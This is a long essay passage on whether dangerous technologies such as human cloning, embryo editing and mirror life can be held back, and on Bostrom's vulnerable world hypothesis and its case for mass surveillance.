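In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult sheep's cell. She was the only live lamb from 277 attempts. Many people expected a cloned baby within a few years.

Some people wanted to clone humans. Richard Seed, an American physicist, said in 1998 that he would do so. The fertility specialists Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos announced similar plans in 2001. Clonaid, a company with ties to a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, said in December 2002 that a woman had given birth to the first clone. None of them produced evidence of a clone, and nearly thirty years after Dolly, no human clone has been confirmed.

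It is hard to say when human cloning became feasible. Researchers in Oregon cloned human embryos in 2013, but only to obtain stem cells, not to start a pregnancy. In 2018 a team in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep. The team put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy infants. A doctor who tried this with women would need many volunteers, and there would probably be many miscarriages.

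Dozens of countries have banned reproductive cloning. Britain made it a crime in 2001, punishable by up to ten years in prison, and the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it in 2005. The United States has no federal law specifically forbidding reproductive cloning. So the controls had large gaps, and the coercion came from ordinary criminal laws that prosecutors have hardly needed to use.

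The absence of human cloning is a weaker counterexample to the inevitability claim than it looks, because demand was weak. Most people who cannot conceive want a child, not particularly a copy of themselves, and fertility clinics can usually offer them something safer. Where customers do want copies, cloning has become a business, and companies will clone a pet dog for about $50,000.

### Edited embryos

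Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. It became feasible soon after 2012, when scientists developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA. In 2015, Chinese researchers reported that they had edited human embryos that could not have developed into babies. Later that year, an international summit of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed that it was acceptable.

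The norm lasted less than three years. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practicing medicine illegally, and gave two collaborators shorter sentences.

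This is an ideal example for anyone who believes premise 2. Nearly every expert agreed that nobody should do it yet, and He Jiankui did it anyway. A journalist, Antonio Regalado, discovered the project through a public registry of clinical trials; no surveillance system caught He. Joy had hoped that scientists would report one another, but several American scientists already knew about He's plans and none raised a public alarm, though some had tried to talk him out of them.

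One success did not lead to many others, which fits the inevitability claim less well. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but he never announced a pregnancy. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Françoise Baylis and colleagues, 2020) found policies on the subject in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions, and none expressly permitted it.

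Commercial interest has returned. In 2025 the American startups Preventive and Manhattan Genomics said they would research embryo editing to prevent disease, and Preventive announced about $30 million in funding. In May of that year the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and other professional bodies called for a ten-year moratorium. Governments are still adding laws. Japan's parliament passed one in July 2026 to prevent the birth of "designer babies", according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026).

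Editing an embryo's genome endangers few people besides the resulting child and its descendants, so the world could tolerate one violation and punish it afterward. If a ban on contagious weapons failed as often, the result would be disastrous.

### Mirror life

Scientists are trying to establish restraint on mirror life before anyone can build it. Many of the molecules in living cells could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, left-handed or right-handed, but life uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars almost exclusively. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution proceeds in small steps and could not make such a change, so a mirror organism could come only from a laboratory. Immune systems, most antibiotics and the viruses that infect bacteria have to fit the molecules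 they act on, so a mirror bacterium might escape them and spread through people, animals, crops and the wild.

Biologists used to find mirror life attractive. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes the enthusiasm in *Regenesis*, by the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis. They thought mirror organisms would be safe because they would not interact with other life, and useful to industry because natural infections could not harm them. The same properties now alarm people. The European Union, the United States and China all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), but no group is known to be working on one today.

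On December 12, 2024, 38 scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safety features, unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary. The group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and it supported its case with a 299-page technical report, as Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* recounts.

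Other bodies soon took this up. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that a 2025 conference on biotechnology at Asilomar produced a similar statement, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The news site ECOticias reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium on regulation held in Japan by researchers who try to build cells from scratch. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could prepare the way for stronger government action.

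The firmest measure so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026), which prohibits federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. Agencies have up to 180 days to issue detailed rules, and an earlier suspension of federally funded research that might prove dangerous continues until the new system is in place. Researchers who apply for federal money will then have to state in writing whether their work falls into a forbidden category, and a review body may audit up to a quarter of the denials each year. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. These measures are mildly coercive and apply to one profession. The policy does not forbid privately funded work, and the government acknowledges that doing so would require further legislation.

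Mirror life fits poorly with two of von Neumann's claims. He doubted that industrial civilization would accept limits on invention before a disaster had happened, but many leading scientists asked for limits on mirror life at least a decade in advance. He also thought that useful and harmful techniques were too closely related to separate. But Sebastian Oehm, who cofounded a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that this debate is easier than most because mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse.

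The separation is imperfect. A mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that would assemble mirror proteins, could make drugs easier to manufacture, but it would also be a large step toward a living mirror cell. Scientists disagree about whether anyone should build one. Oehm argues for drawing the line well short of the final danger, so that everyone stays safe even if people break the rule slightly.

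Some scientists doubt that mirror cells are so dangerous. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that the evidence for immune evasion is not strong and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. If Perrin is right, the restraint is partly a mistake and may fade as people learn more.

The absence of mirror life is not yet evidence against the inevitability claim, because nobody can make it. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) puts it ten to thirty years away. Giving up a technology is fairly easy when nobody can make it and few people still want it. It will be harder later, because continued progress could reduce the cost and widen the range of people who might try, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* warns.

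### A study of resisted temptations

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, covers cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly have fallen on others. This excludes a government that gives up a weapon for its own safety. The group found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, and then chose promising ones to study.

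AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger completed three case studies. The largest is geoengineering, which here means releasing particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Many countries could afford that, so under the simplest version of the unilateralist's curse one of them should already have started, but none has. Most climate scientists opposed the research, which made funding scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against particular experiments.

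The other two cases are nuclear power, which some countries banned or made too expensive through regulation, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that between 100,000 and a million people died because challenge trials were not used for COVID-19 vaccines. Drug companies had a great deal to gain from faster testing, but the ethics boards that review trials are blamed when a volunteer dies and get little credit when a vaccine arrives early.

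AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms can be a strong deterrent, especially when enforceable regulation supports them, and that scientists have unusual influence while a technology is young. They can encourage research as well as deter it. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. The study also found that restricting use slows development, because engineers normally learn to make things cheaper by making more of them. Nuclear reactor costs fell this way until about 1970.

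The main weakness, as AI Impacts itself acknowledges, is that the benefits were enormous for society but it is unclear who could have profited from them. A vaccine that arrives a month early saves many lives without necessarily earning its maker much more money. So the temptation people resisted may have been far smaller than the total benefits suggest.

Companies have built hundreds of nuclear reactors, and researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, so these two cases show that societies can limit how widely people use a technology, but not that they can prevent its use entirely. Only geoengineering comes close to being completely unused, and the restraint is loosening. A startup called Make Sunsets has released balloons carrying tiny amounts of sulfur since 2022, and in 2025 the British research agency ARIA announced funding that included small outdoor experiments.

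### What would count against the claim

AI Impacts searched for examples of restraint, just as Ogburn and Thomas searched for simultaneous inventions. We can't use either list to estimate how often restraint succeeds, because nobody knows how many cases are missing.

The list of technologies that were possible but never built probably omits many, since a technology that nobody builds leaves little trace. If a laboratory director quietly turns down a proposal for a new weapon, there may be no patent, prototype or public document for a historian to find. Secrecy can also put false examples on the list. In 1978 a careful observer might have cited the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that the great powers could give up a whole class of weapons, but the Soviet Union was secretly developing biological weapons in violation of it.

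Other technologies lapsed because people stopped wanting them. AI Impacts lists airships among the plausible cases it has not investigated, but airplanes could do most of the same work better. Such examples count against the literal claim that whatever can be built will be built, but they do not show that anyone could hold back a technology people badly want.

A defender of the inevitability claim can also answer every example with "not yet". This is logically safe, but it makes the claim useless for deciding what to do. Someone who opposes a ban because it would soon fail is making a prediction about the next few decades, and such a prediction can turn out wrong. A fair counterexample would meet four conditions:

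- Someone has done something so similar that the technology is clearly feasible.
- A capable actor wants it and could pay for it.
- No substitute offers the same benefit more cheaply or safely.
- It remains unbuilt for a period that both sides agreed on beforehand.

Human cloning meets the first condition and arguably fails the third. Geoengineering meets the first three conditions better, but nobody agreed on a time period, and the reasons to use it will grow as the planet warms.

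Even without such an agreement, years without a success are evidence about how likely one is. Suppose one person thinks the chance of a first human clone has been 10% a year since Dolly, and another thinks 1%. The probability of thirty years without a clone is about 4% on the first estimate and 74% on the second, so the record fits the second far better. Counting from the cloned monkeys of 2018 instead, the probabilities for nine years are 39% and 91%, which makes the evidence much weaker. Both calculations assume that a secret clone would have come to light by now.

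This kind of calculation can show that the hazard was low, but not whether laws, fear or indifference kept it low. Comparing places with similar needs but different rules helps identify the cause. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors. Neighboring Italy closed its last reactors in 1990 after a referendum, without unusual surveillance of its population, though it has imported a good deal of French nuclear electricity since.

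## The vulnerable world hypothesis and its case for surveillance

The world could withstand He Jiankui's violation of the norm against editing embryos. The vulnerable world hypothesis concerns technologies for which a single violation, or a few hundred, would be catastrophic. It is the best-developed case for watching everyone, but its surveillance has a different purpose from that in premise 3.

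In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that can't be put back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy.

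According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that are extremely likely to devastate civilization, unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is the present world order, which has three features:

1. Policing is limited. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts, even acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
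2. Global governance is limited. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. Motives are diverse. Many people and governments pursue money, power or comfort, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a drop of more than 50% in world GDP lasting over a decade. As a share of population, 15% is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. Bostrom chose a threshold below extinction, but wanted it high enough that even people who distrust surveillance and world government might accept them to prevent such a disaster.

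Part of the conclusion follows from the definition of a black ball. A technology counts as one only if vaccines, ordinary police work and ordinary treaties could not contain it. Anyone who accepts the hypothesis therefore has to choose between devastation and much stronger policing or governance, and the real dispute is about whether such a technology exists.

### Easy nukes

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to produce. But the energy itself is cheap. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculated that as much electricity as the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 at wholesale prices.

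Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In his scenario, Szilard is the first to discover this and tries to keep it secret. Few physicists will listen if he asks them to stop publishing without telling them why, but explaining would spread the secret. Other people will discover it anyway as physics advances.

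Suppose Szilard and Albert Einstein persuade the American government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. Universities close their physics departments, and the dismissed physicists try to guess the reason. Some guess correctly. A few of them share the secret with friends to show off, or publish it because they oppose the ban. Foreign scientists discover it independently.

The government could instead try to remove the materials. Civilization cannot do without metal, so the government bans glass and seizes batteries and magnets, probably after several cities have burned. But pieces of glass remain scattered across the landscape, so the police raid homes, pay informants, monitor communications and perhaps execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order collapses into nuclear civil wars, which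 may end only when nobody can make a bomb anymore.

In this story, the harshest repression comes from governments that failed to prevent the first attacks and are improvising afterward. Frightened survivors may accept measures far worse than any they would have tolerated before. The story reverses premise 4 and challenges people who oppose prevention for fear of tyranny, because they assume that doing nothing would preserve their liberty.

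Bostrom stipulates that the materials are everywhere and that no defense is available, so the story does not show that such a discovery is likely. Real nuclear weapons need a rare ingredient, which is a large part of why governments have been able to control them.

### Where surveillance would help

Bostrom sorts the ways in which a civilization could be vulnerable into four types, and surveillance is central to only one of them.

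"Easy nukes" is a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would almost certainly devastate civilization with it. The more destructive the technology, the less easy it has to be. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a virus that would kill billions after a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die, so the police would have to detect their preparations and intervene in time. Surveillance could help the police do this if the preparations took long enough and looked different from legitimate work.

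In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s each superpower could retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack, partly because its missile submarines were hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever attacked first would have suffered fairly little damage, and each side's fear that the other would strike first could have started a war neither wanted.

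Domestic surveillance would do little about this danger, because it comes from governments themselves. Surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but it could also make war worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and propagandize their own people. Bostrom's remedy is a global authority that can ban the attack and enforce the ban.

A Type-2b vulnerability arises when a great many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. In the scenario "worse global warming", the climate is so sensitive to carbon dioxide that the planet is heading for 15 or 20 degrees Celsius of warming instead of about three. Governments could penalize polluters afterward instead of having the police stop each act in advance, because emissions build up slowly and it does not matter much if a few polluters escape. The hard part is getting enough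 governments to agree on the rules. Bostrom allows that surveillance might matter more in other cases, such as an invention that made it much easier for criminal organizations to expand.

Finally, a Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden risk that devastates civilization by accident. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that converts the whole planet into an exotic form of matter, though he considers this extremely unlikely. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But American scientists made a serious mistake about Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in 1954. They expected it to release about six megatons of energy, and it released fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

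Surveillance would be nearly useless against an accident of this kind, because the scientists would be doing legal work that they and their government believed was worth the risk. Greater caution could help, but only if less cautious people did not run the same experiment instead.

### Restricting technology and changing people

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He thinks restricting technology and changing motives would offer only limited protection.

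He doubts that people could avoid every black ball by giving up technology, mainly because they would have to stop nearly all invention everywhere. He counts scientific ideas and ways of organizing people as technology too. He argues that a general halt would be unrealistic and that, if it succeeded, the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom does favor narrower restrictions. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for making bombs easier to build. He also supports differential technological development, but points out that it cannot solve the problem alone if a weapon stays much easier to make than any defense against it.

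In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that the urn makes invention look more random than it is. He wants researchers to map possible technologies and the links between them, as "tech trees" do in strategy games, so they can find the black balls before anyone draws them. He writes that someone who knows nothing about cars may think a broken one is hopeless, but a good mechanic with a mental map of the parts can find the fault.

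Mirror life supports Bostrom, because biologists recognized its danger at least a decade before anyone could make a mirror cell. But identifying black-ball technologies would also help anyone looking for one. Bostrom notes that research on risks can increase them by producing dangerous information, and Szilard faces the same dilemma in the easy nukes scenario.

Some philosophers advocate changing people's motives. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that human moral psychology evolved for life in small groups and is inadequate for the power people now have. They proposed "moral enhancement", which could include drugs or genetic changes as well as education.

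Bostrom thinks a change of motives could help a lot when only a few governments are dangerous. Two rival nuclear powers would have little to fear from a first strike that was safe for the attacker if they felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. A change of motives would help much less when many ordinary people each do slight damage. He suspects that at least half the world's population would take a harmful action that saved them 1% of their income. Making people twice as altruistic, so that it took a saving of 2% to tempt them, would prevent disaster only where the action saved them between 1% and 2%.

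Bostrom is most pessimistic about reducing the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Some technologies would need only one such person, so making them rarer would not be enough unless none remained. Other technologies would need more attackers, depending on how many people each could kill. Killing 15% of humanity would take about 1,250 successful attacks if each killed a million people, or thirteen if each killed a hundred million.

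Nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would require to cause devastation. Suppose the number is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range, such as 1 to 10 or 10 to 100. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the required number lies between the residual's new size and its old one. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two covers about 30% of a tenfold range (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30). If there are between three and six possible ranges, halving the residual prevents devastation in only about 5% to 10% of cases, which agrees with Bostrom's rough estimate.

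Secrecy, controls on materials and the threat of punishment all work against some dangers, but Bostrom sees none of them as a general solution. That leaves preventive policing and global governance, and he thinks some dangers would require both. If one person could kill billions with a virus, he argues, every country would need the means to stop its own citizens from doing so. He compares a country that refused, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. The system would therefore have to coerce governments as well as individuals. He adds that the hypothesis is compatible with one dominant superpower imposing the system on everyone else.

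### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates this kind of policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the video and sound in real time. If it detects something suspicious, it alerts a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone, an inspector or the police. People may take off their tags only in places where other sensors cover them.

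The system includes some protections. It automatically blurs intimate body parts, it can hide people's faces unless they are needed for an investigation, and both software and human supervisors monitor the officers. Encryption would not keep messages private, because the cameras would capture whatever people typed. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of how a government could use such a system.

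Bostrom calculated that monitoring everyone on earth would take less than 1% of world GDP if it cost about $140 per person per year. For today's 8.3 billion people, the total would be about $1.16 trillion a year. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts this year's world GDP at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates and $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices between countries. The Panopticon would therefore cost about 0.9% of world GDP by the first measure and 0.5% by the second. Using 2018 figures, the results are about 1.2% and 0.8%, so when Bostrom was writing, his claim was true only at purchasing power parity.

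But the $140 is a hypothetical price, not an estimate. It comes to 38 cents a day, which would have to pay for the device, a constant data connection, the computing needed to interpret the data around the clock, and the staff. In the poorest countries, $140 is more than a tenth of annual output per person, so richer countries would have to pay for much of the system. Even so, money is probably not the main obstacle, since the total of $1.16 trillion is less than half of world military spending.

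Bostrom argues that waiting until a black ball appears to build the Panopticon could be too late, because building it would take years and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. For example, a laboratory could publish a result, and a blogger could explain the next week how anyone might use it to kill millions. He also doubts that governments would cooperate quickly even with more warning, because they have lived with an obvious risk of nuclear war for decades without eliminating the weapons. He therefore suggests that a government might build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, though he acknowledges that this could make oppression more likely.

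Building the Panopticon early would not solve the whole problem, because software can look for suspicious behavior only if somebody knows which behavior is suspicious. In the easy nukes thought experiment, a man handling glass, metal and a battery looks as if he is mending a lamp until the authorities learn that these materials can make a nuclear bomb. The Panopticon could stop him only if its operators found this out no later than he did. They would then have to program the system to detect bomb-making without teaching everyone who worked on it how to destroy a city.

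Bostrom regards the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. He offers a *pro tanto* reason for surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and does not claim that surveillance would be best on balance. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

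Critics sometimes miss that Bostrom did not argue for surveillance all things considered. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described his plan as a "one-size-fits-all antidote". When a commenter objected, the post's author conceded the point and agreed that the wording was sloppy. Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to begin with partial measures, such as better oversight of biology laboratories.

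He also warns that mass surveillance could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and make people more guarded and conventional. But he does not weigh these drawbacks against the benefits.

### A blunter version

Michael Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, reached a similar place from the opposite political direction. Huemer is a libertarian philosopher at the University of Colorado, and he presented the argument as an important objection to his own view that he found hard to answer. It has six steps:

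1. The future is extremely valuable. If humanity lasts another million years, with 8 billion people at a time who each live for 80 years, there will be 100 trillion future lives. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century therefore has an expected cost of 100 million lives.
2. As technology advances, it becomes more powerful and cheaper to use, and people can still turn it to evil as well as good.
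3. If this continues, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everyone, cheaply and easily.
4. Among 8 billion people, at least one will want to.
5. Targeted restrictions and defensive technologies may not save us.
6. So everyone may need to be under close watch at all times, government officials especially.

Huemer gives two reasons for the fifth step. People may not be able to foresee every threat, so they will not know what to restrict or defend against. Destroying things is also usually cheaper than protecting them. As he tells it, when the Soviet Union was considering a missile defense system, the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said that the United States would build more missiles, because they cost less than defenses against them. Huemer ends by asking readers for a better solution.

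One reader mentioned the moral enhancement that Persson and Savulescu had proposed, and another suggested that culture might have the same effect. Huemer replied that people still commit suicide and murder, even though evolution has programmed them to survive and culture has trained them not to murder. These influences make killers rare, but not rare enough to keep the world safe if each of 8 billion people can destroy it.

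Huemer admitted that he chose the title *The Case for Tyranny* to attract clicks. He was defending only a "pretty intrusive state", not concentration camps or a ban on criticizing the government. He assumes that a state could monitor people constantly without the repression that would make it a tyranny, so his argument does not support premise 4.

The third step is the weakest, because technology could keep getting cheaper and more powerful without ever allowing one person to kill everybody. A weapon may continue to need a rare material or a large organization. Nuclear weapons have existed for more than eighty years, and no individual or private group is known to have had one. Defense also sometimes succeeds. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before a fairly cheap vaccine eradicated it.

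Bostrom's version needs weaker assumptions. The deaths of more than a billion living people are bad enough to support it, however much future lives are worth. It also applies even if no single person could destroy everything, because hundreds of people who each destroyed a city would also devastate civilization.

### Stopping use and stopping invention

Premise 3 claims that only worldwide surveillance and coercion would suffice to prevent people from building a dangerous technology. Bostrom and Huemer both seem to support it, but Bostrom describes surveillance that would let police stop people from using such a technology for mass destruction after it has arrived. He thinks that strong enough policing and global governance would make it safe for science and technology to continue.

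| | Inevitability argument | Vulnerable world hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| What surveillance is meant to stop | Building the technology | Using it for mass destruction |
| What happens to invention | It stops, at least in the dangerous field | It continues |
| When prevention has failed | When one person or group builds it | When attacks devastate civilization |
| What follows if the argument is sound | Give up on prevention, or accept the surveillance | There is a strong reason for surveillance, to weigh against its costs |

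The two arguments are logically independent. Someone could believe that people will eventually build everything they can but that none of it will be a black ball, and so have no reason to want the Panopticon. Someone else could reject the inevitability claim because they expect people to hold back many technologies, yet still consider the world vulnerable because they think at least one black ball will get through.

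The difference also affects how surveillance would change ordinary life. To prevent an invention, the police would need to supervise research and possibly suppress ideas, as the American government tries to do when it bans nuclear physics in the story. If they only had to prevent its use, they could leave the physicists alone, but they would have to watch everyone else, because anyone with a battery could be a bomber.

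For some technologies, Bostrom's police would end up controlling invention too. A contagious virus may escape while somebody is making it, so the police would have to stop the work in the laboratory. An experiment with a hidden risk could devastate civilization the first time anyone tried it. The police would also have little reason to let someone finish building a weapon that has no peaceful use.

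### How many people want mass destruction?

Bostrom accepts that hardly anyone wants to destroy civilization, but thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of 8.3 billion people, one in a million is about 8,000. If each of them destroyed a city, civilization would not survive.

Bostrom gives no data for this figure, and good data would be hard to find, since nobody has ever had the opportunity he describes. The nearest evidence comes from people who can kill on a smaller scale. In 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot, deliberately crashed an airliner into the French Alps, killing himself and 149 other people. Only a few hundred thousand people in the world fly airliners, and airlines screen them, but other pilots have done similar things. Lubitz's crime suggests that the residual is not empty. But wanting to kill a million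 strangers is much odder, so we can't use his case to estimate how many people would do it.

The risk also depends on how many of the 8,000 could act. Suppose that only 30,000 specialists can make a certain weapon, and that one in a million of them is willing to use it. The expected number of attackers is then 0.03, so there is about a 3% chance that there are any. If ten million people can make the weapon, the expected number is ten, and the chance that there are none is less than one in 20,000. The objection is therefore good only while the weapon is difficult to make.

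Even the 3% may be too low, because it is based on the assumption that willingness and skill are unrelated. People who want to cause mass destruction may learn the necessary skills or recruit experts. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, attracted members with scientific training. New people also join the profession every year, so a small risk today adds up over the decades.

Ćirković's criticism is that the size of the residual depends on how governments treat people. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death. She comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade the earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the people who would want to end civilization. If so, surveillance that grew oppressive could create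 more of the people it was meant to catch. He would rather focus on limiting totalitarian movements and deradicalizing their followers and victims.

A novel is not evidence that surveillance creates more attackers, and Aum Shinrikyo formed in a free and prosperous democracy. But the effect is plausible, so an estimate of the Panopticon's benefit can't assume that the number of attackers would stay the same. Ćirković accepts that deradicalization might not reduce the residual to zero. He expects it to give us more time, and he allows that if we are unlucky, something like the Panopticon could be necessary.

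### An urn without a black ball

The urn may also contain no black ball. Nielsen calls this the Friendly World Hypothesis. In his rough formulation, people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He thinks there is a continuum of positions between this hypothesis and Bostrom's, so he does not define them as exact opposites.

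The best evidence for a friendly world is that civilization has survived an enormous number of inventions, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Suppose that every new invention has the same unknown chance of being a black ball, and that before looking at history we considered every value of that chance equally likely. After n harmless inventions, the probability that the next m will also be harmless is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The next invention is then almost certainly safe, but if people make as many inventions again, the probability that all of them are safe is only about one half.

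Someone who began with substantial confidence that there are no black balls would reach a more optimistic answer. On the other hand, the calculation treats a plow and an engineered virus as draws from the same urn, though recent inventions give people much more power to destroy. It also doesn't account for the fact that if anyone had drawn a black ball in the past, there might be nobody left to do the counting.

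The danger of a technology can also be hard to recognize in advance. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew a great deal about explosives, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, since carbon dioxide puts out most fires. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so a chemist who made a little oxygen and an intense spark might set the whole surface alight. Until the inhabitants understood the chemistry, they would have every reason to think their world was safe. Nielsen has made only basic checks of whether this would work, but even an inexact example shows how a simple recipe for catastrophe could remain undiscovered.

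Nielsen does not think ordinary testing can settle whether the Friendly World Hypothesis is true. Inventing a cheap way to kill everybody would count heavily against it, but nobody should try to invent one. No number of safe inventions could prove it, because it also covers technologies that people have not yet imagined. Nielsen believed in a friendly world for most of his life but has come to doubt it. He finds that many technology enthusiasts assume a friendly world without arguing for it.

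Nielsen is nonetheless extremely reluctant to accept the Panopticon, and suspects that there are other ways out. He asks whether people could design a surveillance system that detected catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those they have today. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", though by "provably" he means very strong technical and institutional safeguards, not literally a mathematical proof. He finds it encouraging that most existing surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious improvements to make. The idea is only a sketch so far, and he does not say who would enforce the guarantees against the system's operators.

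## When prevention requires watching everyone, and when it does not

Bostrom designed the High-tech Panopticon for "easy nukes", weapons that anyone could make from things found in every home. Most dangerous technologies need something harder to get. Leaded gasoline, for example, damaged children's brains in every country that had cars. Governments got rid of it without monitoring drivers, because a handful of chemical companies made the lead additive and several hundred refineries mixed it in. This took decades, and the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, Algeria, stopped in 2021. By contrast, when the United States banned alcohol in 1920, many people made liquor themselves, because they needed only sugar, yeast and a kettle.

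Both bans covered things people wanted, but the lead ban was much easier to enforce because of how the product was made. At least five features of a technology affect how intrusive a ban on it must be.

The more actors there are who could build a dangerous technology, the more people somebody might have to watch. Inspectors can visit thirty governments, but there are too many people with biology degrees to visit them all.

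A choke point is a scarce input, or a small set of suppliers, that all work on a technology depends on. The police can watch the sellers and leave most other people alone, so the number of actors able to develop the technology can matter much less. This works only while nobody can get around the choke point.

Inspectors must also tell forbidden work from legitimate work. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, so finding one is weak evidence of weapons work. Banning possession of a material itself sometimes helps, because an inspector who finds it then doesn't need to know what the owner meant to do with it.

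The less time it takes to build a weapon, the more often inspectors have to visit. Suppose a weapon takes three months to build and inspectors come once a year. A builder who doesn't know the date has a 75% chance of finishing between visits. If inspectors came every month, the builder couldn't finish between visits. But if the work takes three days, even monthly inspections would miss it about 90% of the time.

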